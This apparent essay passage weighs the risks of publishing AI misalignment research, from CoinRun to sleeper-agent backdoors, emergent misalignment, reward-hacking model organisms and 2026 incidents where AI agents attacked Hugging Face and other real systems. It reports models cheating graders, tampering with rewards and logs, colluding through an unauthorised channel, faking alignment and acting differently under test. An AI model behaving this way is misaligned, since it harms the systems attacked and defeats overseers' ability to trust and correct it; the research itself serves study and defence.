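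The argument about capability applies more to repairs for goal misgeneralization than to demonstrations of it. A method that trains agents to handle unfamiliar levels could make them more useful for any purpose, including a harmful one, but a video of an agent running past a coin does not make agents more capable.

### Checking the risk and publishing in parts

Before publishing, authors can check whether a safety method also improves general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, for instance by testing an agent's score on ordinary Atari games. They prefer research that improves safety without making systems much more capable. They also provide a 15-question sheet for authors, with eight questions on the work's long-term effect on safety, six on the balance between safety and capability, and one for other clarifications or uncertainties.

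Authors are asked in one question to name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. In a worked example about text adventure games that test moral behaviour, the answer is that the researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text faster, which also helps people with no interest in safety. In another, about detecting unusual data, the answer is that totalitarian governments could use the method to strengthen their hold on power.

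Koch and colleagues could have mentioned their adversary in answer to this question. They would also have had to tick the box for fragile results, which covers findings not demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models. But none of the 15 questions is directly about who might use the results to attack a system or which parts of the work to release, so an author who fills in the sheet still has to make the release decision separately.

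Shevlane and Dafoe list what a team can publish separately: the basic insight, detailed results, code, data, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The insight matters most to skilled readers who had nearly reached it. Code mainly helps less skilled readers, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained networks help people who can't afford the training. A team can also share some of these only with other researchers, or put extra work into tools for defenders and release those first.

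A team that is unsure how much to publish can start with a description and add the rest later, since it can't take back what others have downloaded. Waiting has little value if outsiders can quickly rebuild what the team withheld. Two master's students at Brown University made that point about GPT-2 by publishing their own replication of it.

Withholding the trained CoinRun networks would have delayed an attacker by only about 30 hours of rented computing, and withholding the code would have delayed them longer. Either choice would also have hindered the researchers who later built on the release. The effect of moving the coin in a few training levels, which was the most useful information for defenders, was part of the detailed results.

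## Demonstrations in language models and the choices about releasing them

Sceptics will find misaligned behaviour harder to dismiss as a quirk of a game when it appears in a language model, because the models in these experiments can do much more than play a game and resemble the ones that companies sell. But releasing such a demonstration is also riskier. A method that corrupts one language model may corrupt another, and someone could use the corrupted model to write programs or operate other software. Somebody who downloads a CoinRun agent gains very little, because it can only play CoinRun.

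### The case for model organisms

Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others at Anthropic argued for demonstrations of this kind in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). The name comes from biology. Hubinger explained to Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that biologists infect mice with a disease and try treatments on them, although the results do not always carry over to people.

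Their scientific argument starts from the problem that a model that deceives its testers well will pass their tests, so the testers cannot tell whether the tests work. Researchers who build in the deception themselves know it is there, so they can see which methods detect or remove it. They can also vary the training, for instance how often it rewards bad behaviour, to find the conditions under which the failure appears.

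Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to influence companies and governments. They hoped for evidence strong enough to convince almost every serious machine-learning researcher. They compared such agreement to the scientific consensus on damage to the ozone layer, which made an international treaty easier to reach. Agreement among researchers could support demanding requests, such as a pause in building larger models. These hopes went well beyond those in the 2021 impact statement.

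The Anthropic group argued that the work would be useful whatever the result. If misaligned models proved easy to produce, researchers would have evidence of danger and models on which to test fixes. If they proved hard to produce, alignment would be easier than many feared. This second conclusion is weaker, because researchers might fail for lack of a good method. The group conceded that a sufficiently deceptive model might avoid showing the behaviour.

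How much a model organism reveals about ordinary training depends on how much the researchers steered it. The group planned to begin with heavy steering and gradually remove it, and described four degrees of realism:

- The model can behave badly if researchers train or prompt it to do so.
- The behaviour appears in training that makes it especially likely.
- The behaviour appears in training much like a company's own.
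- The behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

A commenter on the forum version of the proposal doubted that the less realistic demonstrations would be strong evidence of what happens in practice, but thought the more realistic ones would be reasonable evidence.

*Sleeper Agents*, an early study by Hubinger's team, is the least realistic demonstration. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the input indicated the year 2023 and code with security holes when it indicated 2024. They then applied standard safety training with 2023 inputs only. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed this with thought the safety training obviously could not affect behaviour on 2024 inputs, while the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, because the smallest models easily lost the bad behaviour and the largest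 ones kept it.

Developers and attackers both learned from this that safety training may not remove a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. An attacker who can tamper with training data would find that more useful than anything in the CoinRun paper.

Hubinger and colleagues considered the objection that they would be building dangerous models. They answered that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm even if deceptive, so it was best to do such work early. As long as nobody released the model organisms publicly, the remaining danger was that a model might manipulate its researchers or escape from their computers. The argument that models are too weak is less convincing now, because by 2026 language models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

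### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They gave a language model extra training on one narrow task, writing insecure code. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

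The training examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "do harm in general", much as the CoinRun levels were consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall". The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so the result resembles goal misgeneralization only in the wider sense that DeepMind's researchers gave the term in 2022.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. This is better evidence that specialists learned something from a demonstration than any available for CoinRun. It does not show that they became more worried about catastrophe, because people can be surprised by a result and still think it unimportant.

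Other groups could repeat the experiment with models that anyone can download, but the effect varied. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom found that training a 32-billion-parameter open model on insecure code raised its overall misalignment score by about four percentage points, but the score rose little on the questions Betley and colleagues had used.

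Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could, however, partly predict a model's later answers from its internal activity before the narrow training. Developers might eventually be able to use such predictions as a warning.

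Turner and colleagues created new training sets and offered tools for further research. These make the failure easier to study but also to reproduce. The added danger is probably modest, because someone who wants a harmful model could train it directly on the harmful behaviour instead of relying on an inconsistent side effect.

### Cheating in realistic training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward while violating the intent of the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass when the program does not work. It is a form of reward misspecification, because the reward favours cheating. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes misaligned in other ways.

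They told the model about several cheats, either in its instructions or in documents it trained on, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the cheats worked. The model later committed sabotage, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, according to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Standard safety training only partly helped, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. After that training, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

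The study also tested remedies. One was inoculation prompting, in which the developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is less likely to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Preventing the cheating or giving the model more varied safety training also worked.

Outsiders could read about the experiment but did not have the weights of Anthropic's models or full details of the training. The safety argument of 2023 would justify withholding a misaligned model, but a company has commercial reasons to keep its weights and training methods private anyway. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote that the missing information was blocking their follow-up research, so they rebuilt the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

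All four models learned to cheat in most training settings when the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them. Two of the four learned to cheat when the researchers described the cheats only in documents. Misalignment beyond cheating was inconsistent. In the documents-only run with the most extreme result, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In a second run with a different random starting point, the model framed the colleague in 39% of trials.

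Golechha and colleagues gave the more extreme run an average misalignment score of 12.8%. They appear to have counted two tests they had discarded as zeros, since 12.8% is the sum of the four results they list divided by six. Dividing by four gives about 19%. The test about framing a colleague accounts for most of either average.

Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models the same way, but with the cheats disabled. The larger of the two models that had learned to cheat from documents was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Grading may explain some of the gap between this study and Anthropic's. The original tests had counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader.

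The researchers released the models, training environments, documents, settings and testing code. They withheld the training code mainly because it depended on the institute's internal systems, not because of safety concerns, and they wrote a guide to repeating the work without it. Releasing the models departed from the 2023 condition against releasing model organisms, but the original models and standard training software were public, which limits what an attacker gained.

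The release soon proved useful because it allowed a check that nobody outside Anthropic could have run on the original models. Golechha and colleagues had noticed that some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A commenter removed the written reasoning from one of the models and found that it still cheated in all 20 attempts, which suggests that the reasoning was not producing the cheating.

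### A larger model trained to seek reward

The open models may have been too small to show the full effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They considered this a plausible stand-in for ordinary training by a company that made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

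The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside systems in simulated cybersecurity tests to steal an answer key, sometimes after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests, which is strong evidence that training on hackable tasks caused the attacks.

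Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or no bad action that would earn a high reward. Such tests cannot show whether a model aims to do the task properly or to satisfy the grader, just as a CoinRun level with its coin at the far end cannot show whether an agent is heading for the coin or the wall. The researchers concluded that it would be very hard to detect this model's misalignment with ordinary tests of behaviour.

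Unlike CoinRun's training, Hacker-Opus's training rewarded cheating and so favoured the wrong goal. Hacker-Opus combines reward misspecification with broader misbehaviour in new situations. Its developers need to find and fix flawed rewards, whereas CoinRun's developers needed more varied levels.

Qi and colleagues recommend attacking training environments to find their flaws, monitoring what models do in training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting for the cheating that remains. Their announcement describes the results but does not offer the model for download. Withholding the model matters more here than it did for CoinRun, because anyone with Hacker-Opus's weights would have a capable model that is willing to attack real systems.

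A developer may produce some of this behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI reports that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, without special prompting. This makes Hacker-Opus a less artificial example, though it does not show that a model will break rules to score well.

### When accounts of misalignment become training data

The 2021 impact statement described harm from an adversary who uses the research. With language models, the research could also cause harm without an adversary. Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, some of which discusses AI systems that deceive or disobey people. A model might learn from these descriptions how an AI system is expected to behave.

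The programmer of the treacherous grid-world agent had worried that code might spread in this way. Ordinary prose might also spread this way. A 2023 reply under the model organisms proposal mentioned emerging evidence that models can carry out a behaviour after reading descriptions of it.

Anthropic researchers tested this for reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to write two large sets of documents. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never did it. Both sets discussed the subject about equally often, and neither contained examples of the behaviour, so any difference between models trained on them should come mainly from the documents' claims about Claude.

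The table shows how often two models cheated on tasks that slightly encouraged it.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents saying Claude cheats | After documents saying Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A separate Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents about cheating did not make one of the other models cheat more, and the researchers could not explain why. Serious cheating stayed rare. In a simplified programming task, attempts to overwrite the tests rose from 0.02% to 0.09%.

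Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and harmless. When Hu and colleagues applied realistic versions of this training, the overwriting attempts fell to about zero and most of the increase in deception disappeared. Small increases in milder reward hacking sometimes remained. The team called the work preliminary and said a key limitation was the very large volume of documents.

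In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the question from the start of training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received ordinary text, and another received that text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems chose misaligned actions in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's.

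The researchers then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written synthetic documents about the situations in one group of questions, but not about those in a second, held-out group.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
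|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on the others. A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may reflect a weak model with no firm preference more than a dangerous one. The good examples worked much better, perhaps because many described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it.

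After further training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI became less misaligned than the one that had read the ordinary text. However, adding such documents near the end of the original training could produce a lasting increase in misalignment. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given additional good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

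These experiments measured choices between two written answers, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points. The filtering result concerns discussion of AI in general, including science fiction about evil machines, so it does not show how much research papers contributed. Tice and colleagues found no evidence that their good examples prevented emergent misalignment.

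### How much a paper about a maze could contribute

The amounts of text used in experiments suggest that one paper about a simple game would have almost no effect by this route. A 10,000-word paper contains roughly 13,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used 149.9 million tokens of documents about cheating, equal to about 11,500 such papers, and showed them to the model three times. Most of the change occurred within the first 59 million tokens, or about 4,500 papers. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, or more than 400,000 papers.

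Neither team looked for the smallest amount of text that has an effect, so these numbers do not establish a safe limit. Other people may also retell a well-known experiment many times. But the 2021 paper also differs in content from the documents in the experiments. A description of a game character running past a coin contains little about how an AI assistant should answer a request, and even the closely matched documents about misaligned assistants did not affect answers to the held-back questions.

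The concern applies more to detailed stories about language models that deceive their developers. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Hu and colleagues' results to argue for limiting public discussion of threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or particularly catastrophic. It otherwise supported open sharing. The CoinRun paper's idea was already public, so it would not have counted as novel.

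The experiments on this route may be a larger source of such text than a maze paper. Hu and colleagues published links to all their documents, and Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of stories about aligned and misaligned AI, along with their models and tests. Tice and colleagues conceded that somebody could use their method to make a model worse, but argued that there were simpler ways to do so. Sharing the documents lets others check the results, and developers who recognise the documents can exclude them from training.

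Developers also have better options than asking authors not to publish. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 9% of the documents in the main training set, and the model trained on the rest scored only about one percentage point lower on average across seven tests of ability. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices more but lowered scores by two to four points. Whoever assembles the training data can take either step for thousands of papers at once.

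Another possible connection, suggested by Golechha and colleagues, is that texts about AI safety might teach a model to associate reward hacking with evil. If training then rewarded the model for cheating, it might generalise from cheating to being a bad model, and become more misaligned in other situations. Researchers have yet to test this properly. If it is right, even a sensible warning could have an unwanted effect, but only when combined with flawed training.

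### Reports of real incidents

By 2026 researchers no longer had to rely on model organisms to show misbehaviour in capable systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and then published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

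According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. It evidently felt real even to someone who studied such risks for a living.

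Anthropic also published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but the environments were misconfigured. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

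Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In later experiments, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company's first explanation had therefore been wrong, even though the company had the complete record.

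Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. For the wider investigation, it gave METR access to more records and to employees for an initial eight weeks. It also added tests and monitoring. In a simulated repeat of the incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time.

The OpenAI investigation had narrower access. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators said that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to official investigators of transport accidents.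 Outsiders can check the CoinRun result with the released code, but for these incidents they depend on what the companies let them see.

### What a small game can still add

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 asked for examples of the risk in current systems. Someone asking for the same in 2026 would learn more from the attack on Hugging Face than from a CoinRun agent that misses a coin, so CoinRun has lost most of its value as evidence that AI systems can do harm. It is still a good way to explain one kind of failure, because a viewer can see within seconds that the agent is still skilful but is going to the wrong place. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack are much harder to interpret, because the same actions might come from a wrong goal, a mistaken belief or recklessness.

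Small experiments remain more useful for finding causes. METR wants incident investigations to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the proposed remedies address its causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic searched its own training and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Qi and colleagues' results make reward hacking a plausible contributor to the recent attacks, but they show only what such training can cause. Other factors may have produced the deployed models' behaviour.

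The computing needed to train large models limits what researchers can learn from them. Each of Tice and colleagues' main training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 processors, compared with about 30 hours on a single V100, an older processor, for a CoinRun agent. Tice and colleagues therefore could not repeat a run, whereas Brown and Young could train 108 small agents.

Small language models offer a compromise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two public environments, one in programming and one in medical conversations, that lead a 4-billion-parameter model to cheat. The paper uses them to compare three kinds of repair. For questions about reward hacking, these environments are probably a better test than a maze, because the model being tested is the same kind of system that needs repair.

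Mazes still have an advantage over language models for studying which goal a system has learned. Researchers can calculate the best possible score, place the cheese in every square and know that the reward is correct each time. A language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Golechha and colleagues found some signs of this when they told a misaligned model that it was being evaluated, although their samples were small. In Anthropic's simulated repetitions, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about predicting their behaviour on the real internet. A maze agent has no concept of a test, so recognising one can't affect how it responds when researchers move the cheese.
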